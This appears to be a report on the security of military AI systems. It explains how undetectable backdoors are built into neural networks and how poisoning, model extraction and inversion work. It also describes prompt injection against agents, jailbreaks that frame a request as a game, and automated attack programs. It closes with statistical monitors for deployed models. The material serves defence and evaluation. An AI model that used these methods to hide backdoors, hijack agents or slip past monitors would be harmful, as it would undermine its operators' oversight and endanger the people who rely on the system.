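The black-box version works for any model and uses digital signatures. Producing a valid signature for a message requires a secret key, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The developer adds a signature checker to the model. When part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the model's answer. An inspector could submit inputs for years without hitting a valid signature. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way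 functions). This version doesn't hide the checker from someone who examines the model's internals.

The white-box version covers a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. The developer uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data and code would find nothing wrong. The main proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard, an assumption that also supports encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

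The theorem rules out a universal detector, but neither version fits the target recogniser well. The recogniser has many layers, and developers train all of them. The black-box version also relies on a signature, an exact string of digits that a camera looking through haze would probably garble, although error-correcting codes could make it somewhat more robust. That version seems more threatening to a model that monitors network traffic, because there the attacker composes the input digit by digit.

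Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness in the main white-box construction from 2022. The key gives its holder little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than it provides. Their construction covers deep networks and gives the key holder a provably large advantage. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. But the first layer must be random and stay frozen during training. The backdoor also has a different effect from the 2022 one, making very different inputs produce almost the same output.

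*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, which are closer to the models that suppliers use. The proof assumes that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights also contain added noise. A buyer who has the original weights from a trusted source could see that someone had changed them, though not whether the change was malicious. The attack also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which the same buyer could measure.

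### Why poisoned labels are a weaker route

An attacker who can only poison labels cannot hide a backdoor this well, as Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples teaches a model the trigger rule, a defender with the same number of representative examples, each labelled to show whether it is a trigger, can run the same training and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

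Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both sets of models did no better than chance.

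The defender's difficulty is finding examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose them. This worked when the trigger consisted of up to eight separate strings of text that all had to appear, but usually failed with ten. TrojAI offers similar evidence that a backdoor is easy to recognise once the trigger is known. Simple tests of the internal values of 40 language models recognised active backdoors with an average AUC of 0.935, but the researchers needed the triggers to build the tests. They also used the best layer's score for each backdoor, which somewhat inflates the average.

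The argument is most useful to an owner who trains a model on bought data. It doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, or an attacker who designs the training inputs around the trigger. It may therefore not cover the backdoors with correct labels that the National Academies committee describes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't rely on detection could treat every model as suspect and clean it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

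Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user can still add x and y safely by choosing a random number u, having the program compute x + u and y − u, and then having it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three calculations are correct about 0.85³ = 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who had corrupted the answer specifically for x and y would gain nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

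This works because addition has a known structure that lets one question be replaced by several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows a comparable structure for recognising a launcher in a photograph, so the method can't yet help with the target recogniser. It might suit a model that estimates fuel use from load and distance, if that relationship is nearly linear.

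Adding random noise to the input is simpler, but works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. Further training is also unreliable. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, it weakened the backdoor in some models but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows how to build a network that ordinary further training doesn't change. The owner should easily notice this, however, because the model would never improve when trained on new data.

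TrojAI's researchers concluded that completely removing a backdoor from a model remains an unsolved problem. Cleaning can reduce a backdoor's effect, but it usually lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, even when the model had no backdoor. For a critical system, replacing a suspect model with one of known origin seems safer than trying to repair it.

### What repeated queries reveal

Extraction means copying a model by querying it. The simple recogniser described earlier multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can submit any image and see the exact score can copy it with 1,000 queries. Each query is a black image with one white pixel, and the score is that pixel's weight. If the system returns only "launcher" or "no launcher", these queries don't reveal the weights, because every score is far below the threshold and every answer is "no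 launcher". The attacker then has to search for images near the threshold, which takes more work.

A real network is far harder to copy exactly, so an attacker would usually train an approximate substitute on the recogniser's answers. An enemy could then test camouflage against the copy in private. How much the copy helps depends on how well the enemy could do without it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues on tiny images, attackers who knew nothing about the model did almost as well as those who knew everything. A copy should help most when the recogniser is unlike any public model.

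Inversion recovers information about the training data. For example, an attacker might keep adjusting an image to raise the model's confidence that it shows a launcher. The result may resemble features that the training images shared. The National Academies committee also used "inversion" for attempts to work out a model's internal workings. It warned that inversion attacks succeed even with limited access and can expose the model's limitations. An attack on a military model could reveal which launcher types the department has photographed and which it has missed. An enemy could then use the types least represented in the training data.

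Limiting queries slows both attacks. At 100 queries a day, copying the simple recogniser takes ten days, but an attacker with ten accounts could do it in one day. The limit therefore has to cover groups of related users, and someone has to look for unusual patterns of queries. Returning labels without scores also helps, although operators may need the scores to judge doubtful cases.

None of this protects a recogniser on a captured drone, because the enemy can query the recogniser without limit. Without capturing a drone, an enemy can still learn a few of the recogniser's outputs by putting out decoys and watching which ones the drone circles.

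Differential privacy, another defence the committee mentioned, adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. It can hide whether one photograph was in the training set, but is much less able to hide a fact that thousands of photographs share, such as the department's knowledge of a certain launcher. The noise also tends to reduce accuracy.

### Matching protections to routes

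Data provenance is a record of where each item came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. If developers took a digital fingerprint of each image when they first selected it, they would be able to detect a later replacement by someone who had bought the expired domain that hosted the original, but not an image that was already poisoned when they selected it.

| Route | Main protection | What can still get through |
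|---|---|---|
| Public images | Provenance records and fingerprints | Images poisoned before selection |
| Labelling | Independent relabelling of a sample | Rare errors, and correct labels on misleading images |
| Supplied model | Trusted source, original weights, backdoor detection | A dishonest original supplier |
| Intruder or insider | Zero-trust access and separate networks | Misuse of permissions a person really needs |
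| Queries | Query limits and less detailed answers | Captured equipment and observed behaviour |
| Field data | Review before retraining, then regression tests | Genuine images of scenes the enemy staged |

The National Academies committee expected zero trust to cover "much, if not all" of the attack surface if the Air Force applied it throughout a system's life. That seems too optimistic. Zero trust can verify that an image came from the department's own camera and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether someone put white bars on the trucks in the image to mislead the model. The committee itself noted that open training data may lie outside the zero-trust boundary.

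Zero trust is more convincing against intruders and insiders, because it limits what any one person can reach. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. They also describe computing environments that the operator regularly wipes and rebuilds, so that unauthorised changes don't last. Such measures would have to extend to the supplier's offices, where much of the training takes place.

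### The price of retraining on contested data

Retraining on field data keeps the recogniser up to date, but that data may include scenes the enemy has staged. The National Academies committee warned that corrupted or poisoned data could significantly reduce performance, especially if nobody noticed.

Each retraining requires people to label new images for the regression tests, because the old test set won't cover the new conditions. Someone also has to check where the new training images came from and whether the same odd feature keeps appearing beside the same object. If this work takes two weeks and the enemy changes its camouflage every week, each update will be out of date when it arrives.

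The department could reduce the delay by handling images according to who controlled the scene. Images of its own exercises, with captured or replica equipment, could go into training quickly. It could use images from enemy-controlled territory immediately as test cases, to find where the recogniser performs poorly, but train on them only after review. The drawback is that review would still delay training on the images that show what the enemy is doing now.

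## Red-teaming language models and agents in military use

The target recogniser receives images and picks from a short list of labels. A language model accepts any text a person can type and writes text in reply, so a red team can't list every possible input or mark most of the outputs against an answer key. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database, which it can use over many steps without asking a person each time.

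Suppose a logistics officer has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates a delivery schedule. Two competent officers could summarise the same email differently, and both summaries could be right. A summary could also be accurate in every sentence but leave out an important delay. A red team needs people who know the job to judge such summaries, and they will sometimes disagree.

Model owners may disagree about whether an answer is a failure. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reported on tests by Vals AI in which about half of the commercial models identified military targets when asked directly. Almost all did so once the request was described as part of a game. A company that sells a chatbot to the public would count this as a failure of its safeguards, but a department that wants help with targeting might count a refusal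 as the failure. The owner therefore has to write down what the model should do before a red team can score it. The game result matters to both owners, though, because a rule that is so easy to get around won't restrain a careless user.

Language models also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If an attack works on 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the model resists it. Fifty attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of exposing the weakness.

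An agent's mistakes can also accumulate. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82 per cent of the time if nobody corrects its errors. By the time it finishes, it may have changed the schedule or sent an order.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The officer's agent receives the officer's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part came from the officer, but they can only train the model to respect the marks, and the training is imperfect. A line in the email could therefore make the agent forward the schedule to someone else. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) lists web pages and the output of other tools as other hiding places.

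An attacker can inject instructions into an agent without a password or access to the model, because the agent fetches the text containing them itself. Poisoning a language model, by contrast, requires getting documents into its training data. Zero trust offers only partial protection against injection, since the agent acts with the officer's permissions and its requests look legitimate. Zero trust can still limit the damage if the agent has few permissions. A red team could show how much limiting permissions helps by trying the same injection against an agent that can only read, one that can draft emails and one that can send them.

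DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, in which the Army plans to have agents read data from its network sensors and act against intruders automatically. An Army official worried that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". Intruders can influence the data these agents read, for example through the file names they choose. An injected instruction might make an agent ignore an intruder or disconnect a server that troops need.

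The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, divides red-teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The sequence resembles the cyber phases that Bastian wanted to adapt. Persistence deserves particular attention with agents, because an injected instruction saved in an agent's notes may affect tasks weeks later.

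### What the department has deployed

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial language models, launched abruptly on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that people in at least one Army office saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" and suspected that hackers had put it there.

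On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal. Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because of a dispute over contract terms, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

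Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported in September that about 500,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users rely on it nearly every day and that staff have built 100,000 agents with it. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher user count from an official. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

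The portal is for office work, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Pentagon officials want OpenAI's models used in combat. But the features that make the portal useful also expose it to prompt injection. The Department of War's launch announcement presented Google Search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, as ways to reduce invented answers, but both also bring in text that an outsider may have written. According to the department's release, Grok's version stores projects and reusable "playbooks". A red team should therefore check whether an injected instruction can get into a playbook and reach other users.

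### What is public about the tests

Nextgov reported that ChatGPT Mil underwent months of security testing before its release. A former defence official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. The National Security Agency's work is a form of red-teaming, but the article gives no results and doesn't mention prompt injection.

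The Department of War's releases on ChatGPT Mil and Grok don't mention red-teaming either. They report that both products are accredited at Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. This accreditation concerns the cloud environment that stores and processes the data, and doesn't measure how often the model follows instructions in a hostile email. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions safeguards in the model and the platform, and says that the department's data will stay in the government environment and won't train public models. That protects the data from one kind of leak, but an agent inside the environment could still send a file to the wrong person.

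A press release that doesn't mention the tests is weak evidence that nobody ran them, because a department has good reasons to keep its weaknesses secret. But the omission means outsiders can't judge how well the models resist attack. Under the Senate bill on frontier models that Vincent reported in October, the department would get more information from suppliers, but the public might not.

The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department was asking 25 "power users" which models they preferred, as it looked for alternatives to the Claude models that support Maven Smart System in classified operations. Experienced users can tell which model helps them most, but if that model were also the easiest to hijack, they would be unlikely to notice unless someone attacked it during the trial.

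### More than 800 findings in military medicine

The department's best-documented red-teaming of language models is a medical exercise that the Chief Digital and AI Office ran with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, and announced on 2 January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system volunteered to test three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy, and the organisers concealed the models' names to prevent bias. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* (2025) gives the fullest account.

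Participants reported over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", including bias related to demographics. Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, described these as "more than 800 vulnerabilities". Omitting "potential" matters because a participant's report may turn out to be a misunderstanding or a difference of medical opinion.

Even if every finding were genuine, the total would not give a failure rate, which depends on how many conversations the participants had with the models. There were about four findings per participant. If each participant had ten conversations, there would be roughly 2,000 conversations, and up to 40 per cent of them would contain a finding. With 50 conversations each, at most 8 per cent would. Neither percentage would predict how often the models fail in a clinic, because the participants were looking for failures and most clinicians would not be.

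The total also counts a wrong drug dose the same as an awkward phrase. Fifty people may have reported the same omission, or each finding may be different. To choose between the three models, the department would need separate results for each model in each role, after a similar amount of testing, rather than a combined total.

The exercise does show that clinicians can identify many suspected problems to investigate, which is useful when nobody knows what to look for. The next step is to turn the findings into tests. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department planned repeatable datasets for evaluating future models. The same programme had earlier offered a bounty for finding bias in chatbots. The AI office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

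Making a dataset requires clinicians to agree on what a good answer contains, which may take longer than finding bad answers. Bias is easier to test this way. Testers can give a model the same fictional patient twice, changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and see whether the advice changes when it medically shouldn't. But fictional records may be tidier than real ones, so a model that passes could still struggle with a hurried doctor's abbreviations.

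### The March 2026 request for a common test system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, partnered with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to ask companies for a system that could test any supplier's AI (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, Military Times). The unit wanted an "evaluation harness", software that lets testers plug in a model, run it through a set of tasks and score the results the same way each time. The harness had to avoid systematically favouring any supplier or type of model.

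The request included automated red-teaming with "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". It also included simulated stress and network failures, a safe way to audit agents, and comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) added that the programme was called MYSTIC DEPOT and that the harness must work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection. The tests had to resist "gaming", which would include a supplier training its model on the test questions.

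Suppliers are harder to compare fairly in red-teaming than in an ordinary exam. If testers attack every model with the same 1,000 prompts, the scores are easy to compare, but a model may do well only because earlier testers wrote the prompts to fool a competitor. An automated attacker that adapts to each model gives a better idea of what an enemy could do, but each model then faces different prompts. A sensible test harness would use both methods, and give the adaptive attacker the same number of attempts and the same computing power against every model.

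The Defense Innovation Unit's request for the harness is consistent with the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, which argues that the department should lead its own tests instead of relying on suppliers, and should red-team models before deploying them. That order matters for GenAI.mil, which had already been open for three months when the unit made its request.

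### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Experts are best placed to find a problem that nobody has thought to test for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues' *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) describes a speech model that sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. An automated tester would have missed this unless someone had told it to compare the voices. Experts can also judge whether an alarming answer would work in practice. This was important in a Government Accountability Office investigation covered in Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026). Federal investigators got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the products' safeguards. The result is a reason to repeat the test on GenAI.mil, but it does not show how GenAI.mil would respond, because the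 military versions have different settings.

Ahmad and colleagues ask their experts to record the exact prompt and answer, the type of problem, a risk level and the reason for that level. Records like these could have shown how many of the medical exercise's 800 findings were serious. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that tests of an early version can be out of date by release. The finished product is the only version with all its safeguards, but people are already using it by the time it is tested.

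A crowd covers more kinds of users and more ways of phrasing a request. It can be cheap when the participants volunteer, though the medical exercise still took more than 200 people away from other work. Public contests pay for results. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported prizes of $300,000 for ways to break the safeguards of agents and models from leading companies. That figure excludes the cost of running the contest and the unpaid hours of everyone who didn't win. A public contest also can't test a model on a secret network.

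Automated attackers are programs, often language models themselves, that write attacks, check which ones work and try again. They can repeat a campaign after every update. Zorz described a study by a team from Canadian, Chinese and Swedish universities that tested whether collecting more attacks produces a better defence. Two attack programs targeted the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

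The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. Simple attacks had already succeeded on these tasks, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The difference is small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

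The researchers attribute this to attack programs rewording a trick once they find one that works. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. A supplier who advertises thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested only a handful of techniques. The 800 medical findings may also come from a few techniques, although 200 people probably had more varied ideas than one program.

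The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack program for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on a public set of agent tasks. But attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. ARMOR, the defence against patches, was also less effective once the attackers changed their approach.

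| Method | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Deep, and able to find unfamiliar problems, but limited to a few subjects | High for each hour of work | Low, unless they record exact prompts and settings |
| Crowd | Wide range of users and situations, with many duplicates | Low for each attempt, but sorting the reports takes expert time | Low, because the next crowd will try different things |
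| Automated | Very many attempts, possibly with few techniques | Mostly set-up and computing | High, if testers save the attacks and the model version |

The methods work well together. Ahmad and colleagues describe people writing the first attacks by hand and software generating many variations. The PIPETTE results suggest also reporting how many different techniques worked, not just how many attacks succeeded. For GenAI.mil, the experts should include people who do the department's paperwork, since they know which documents arrive from outside and what damage an agent could do by following instructions in them.

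### How the Air Force scored recommendations

The Air Force's 2025 battle-management experiments show how testers can score open-ended output. In the second, DASH 2, held around July, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. Crews then worked with and without the tools, and testers compared the speed, quantity and quality of their work. DASH 2 was not a red-team exercise, and the tools weren't necessarily language models, but testers of a commander's assistant built on one would also have to score tasks with several acceptable answers.

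Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, described the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human operators produced three in 16 minutes. The software therefore took about 0.8 seconds per course of action and the operators took 320, which probably explains why Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster. Claude added that the courses of action were not all viable. For example, he said, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

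The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, was more positive. It reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm "would have raised" the validity of its recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The testers would need to run the adjusted software on new problems to confirm that prediction. The account doesn't explain how validity was judged.

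Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent were valid, more than 1,800 of each tool's solutions were not. A person would have to check more than 100 solutions a minute to keep pace with one tool. The general's assurance that a human will stay in the loop therefore means little unless the software first cuts the list to a few. The validity of those few would then matter much more than the average validity of the full list.

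In the next experiment, DASH 3, the tools had to plan whole operations, accounting for risk, fuel, time and routes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reported that the best tools' plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for plans that people made in about 19 minutes. The human score is a useful baseline, because without it a tool that got 70 per cent might look unacceptable. But the comparison is between the best tools and typical human performance. The best crew may have done much better than 48 per cent, and the average tool may have done worse than 97 per cent.

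Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the officer in charge also said his team saw no hallucinations. How reassuring this is depends on how many plans they checked. If they found none in 100 plans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A plan can also fail without containing invented facts, for example by ignoring cloud cover.

A red team could build on this scoring by changing one fact at a time. It would give the tool the same target under clear and cloudy skies and check that the tool drops the infrared weapon from the cloudy-sky plan. It could then keep the scenario cloudy and plant a false report of clear weather in the tool's input data. Judges should score both the plan the tool recommends and the plan the crew finally chooses, since a crew that looks outside may catch the error.

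## How an operational performance monitor works

A monitor checks a system for as long as it is in use, whereas a red team attacks it for days or weeks. Every monitor records something about the AI component, computes a statistic from the records, compares the statistic with a threshold, and raises an alarm if the statistic is on the wrong side. A monitor for the target recogniser might record the model's confidence in each label, average it over an hour, and alert the operator if the average falls below 0.85.

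The Pentagon's operational test office has wanted this kind of monitoring for some time. In *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander (2023) called it important to monitor how distribution shift changes the behaviour of deployed models. But there are few agreed methods for doing so. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Practitioners said they lacked trusted guidelines and often did not know what to measure, what baseline to use, or how large a change should trigger a response.

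### One hundred labels and ten errors

The most direct kind of monitor uses a sample of outputs that people have checked by hand. Suppose the recogniser is normally 95 per cent accurate. In each window of time, say a day, analysts label 100 randomly chosen outputs, and ten or more errors raise an alarm. A healthy model makes five errors per window on average, but the number varies by chance. If the errors are independent, the probability of an alarm is:

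P(alarm) = the sum, for k from 10 to 100, of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

Here p is the model's true error rate, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 outputs are wrong. With p = 0.05 the probability is about 3 per cent, which is the false-alarm rate. If accuracy falls to 85 per cent, p is 0.15 and the alarm goes off in about 94 per cent of windows. Moving the threshold changes both figures:

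| Errors needed for an alarm | Alarms at 95% accuracy | Alarms at 90% accuracy | Alarms at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 30% | 84% |

A threshold of ten gives a false alarm about once every five weeks with daily windows, but once every day and a half with hourly windows, and operators may start to ignore alarms that frequent. The right threshold depends on how much a false alarm and a missed failure would each harm the mission. The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates a similar trade-off with an imaginary detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards developers only for detecting attacks, they may build a detector that gives too many false alarms to be usable.

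A fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the error rate, but an alarm threshold of ten errors in 100 labelled outputs detects it in only about half of the windows. Labelling 400 outputs and setting the threshold at 29 errors would detect it in more than 97 per cent of windows, with about the same false-alarm rate, but analysts would have four times as much labelling to do.

The choice of sample matters as much as its size. A hundred successive frames of the same truck amount to little more than one test. Analysts also need to check whole images, including those in which the recogniser detected nothing. If they check only its launcher detections, they can estimate precision but will not find the launchers it missed.

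### Adding up small changes

A separate test for each window ignores earlier windows, so it can miss a small fault that persists. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control that carries the evidence forward:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t − 1) + x(t) − k, with an alarm when S(t) is greater than h

In the labelling example, x(t) is the number of errors in window t. Engineers set k between the healthy average and the level they want to detect, and choose h to control false alarms. With k = 7 and h = 5, the sum usually falls back to zero for a healthy model, which makes about five errors per window. If the recogniser starts making eight errors in every window, the sum grows by one each time and raises an alarm in the sixth window. A fixed threshold of ten errors per window would not detect this change.

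This method suits gradual problems such as dirt building up on a lens. A sudden failure also triggers the alarm, since 13 errors in one window add six to the sum. Engineers can apply the same formula to average confidence or image brightness. They can set k and h by replaying records from a healthy period and counting the false alarms.

### What to measure without labels

Labels often arrive too late to be useful. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that radar targets don't cooperate and that nobody knows in advance when or where they will appear. People have to check an echo by hand, compare several sources or analyse it afterwards to establish what caused it. Most monitors therefore rely on indirect evidence from one of four places.

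| What the monitor checks | Example for the target recogniser | What it needs | What an alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images are darker than those used in training | A reference set of images | Conditions have changed, perhaps harmlessly |
| Confidence | Average confidence has fallen | The model's scores, and labelled images for comparison | The model is probably less accurate |
| Outputs | A "launcher" is moving at 300 km/h | Limits that engineers set in advance | Some outputs must be wrong |
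| Mission results | Patrols find nothing at the reported positions | Reports from people or other sensors | The system is failing, for whatever reason |

A monitor can combine several checks. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a decision module that decides in real time whether to use the model's output or a fallback. The module might check whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, and whether a very small change to the input would change the output.

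### Changes in the inputs

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, distinguishes between methods that track error rates, which need labels, and methods that compare data distributions, which don't. A common example of the second kind is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. To apply it to brightness, engineers calculate the share of images at or below each brightness level, once for a reference set and once for recent images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

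D = the maximum, over all values x, of |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 60 per cent of the reference images have a brightness of 0.4 or less, and 85 per cent of today's images do, D is at least 0.25. With n images in each set, a threshold of about 1.36 × √(2/n) gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The threshold is 0.06 for 1,000 images and 0.006 for 100,000. A camera running at 30 frames a second collects 100,000 images in less than an hour. With that much data, the test will detect changes in brightness far too small to affect the recogniser.

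A monitor can also test many image properties besides brightness. If it runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Engineers can compensate by making each test stricter, but each test is then more likely to miss a real change.

Even a large change in the inputs may do no harm, for example if snow whitens every image but trucks remain easy to recognise. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms in such cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in the inputs also does not reveal what caused it. An input alarm is probably most useful as a prompt for analysts to label some recent images.

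Distribution tests compare groups of images. An out-of-distribution score instead rates how unfamiliar a single input is to the model. The usual scores come from the model's logits, the raw numbers it produces for each label before converting them into probabilities. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe several, including these three:

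- maximum probability, the probability of the most likely label
- entropy, rescaled as 1 + Σ p × log(p), with the number of labels as the base of the logarithm, so that 1 means complete certainty and 0 means that all labels are equally likely
- energy, which is T × log Σ e^(z/T), where z is a logit and T is an adjustable constant

The scores can conflict. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for three labels have the same maximum as probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the entropy score is 0.39 for the first set and 0.14 for the second. Energy also depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of 4 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 10 and 8, but with T = 1 the energy is 4.1 for the first pair and 10.1 for the second. An image that barely activates the model can therefore have an ordinary maximum probability but an unusually low energy.

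None of these scores identifies unfamiliar inputs reliably, a weakness that the National Academies committee saw in AI models in general.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A commander would rather know how often the recogniser is wrong than how unusual its images are. Several methods estimate this error rate from the recogniser's confidence alone. They work best when the recogniser is well calibrated so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

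Suppose developers keep 1,000 labelled images out of training for validation. The recogniser labels 95 per cent of them correctly, with an average confidence of 0.97. In the field, its average confidence falls to 0.90.

The simplest estimate is average confidence, which puts field accuracy at 90 per cent. But the model was slightly overconfident on the validation images, so a second method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in confidence from the known accuracy:

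estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (average validation confidence − average field confidence)

This gives 95 − (97 − 90) = 88 per cent.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, uses a count instead of an average. The recogniser made 50 errors on the 1,000 validation images, so developers find the confidence level that exactly 50 of those outputs fall below, say 0.70. If 180 of 1,000 field outputs fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82 per cent. Some outputs below the threshold can be right, and some above it can be wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) explains that the method works if these two groups are the same size in the new data, as they are in the validation data.

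Developers can also improve the confidence scores first. In temperature scaling, they divide all the logits by a constant, chosen so that average confidence on the validation images matches accuracy. Li and colleagues fitted separate constants and thresholds for each predicted label, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This should help the target recogniser, because its images will show many more trucks than launchers.

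Li and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of tiny photographs and one set of skin-lesion images, under 197 kinds of change. The average error was 10.4 percentage points for difference of confidences and 4.4 for ATC. Combining ATC with temperature scaling and separate settings for each class reduced it to 2.9 points. But when the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error was 27 points with shared settings and 22 with separate ones. A monitor could therefore estimate the recogniser's overall accuracy well while badly misjudging its accuracy on launchers.

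### Much larger errors on radar

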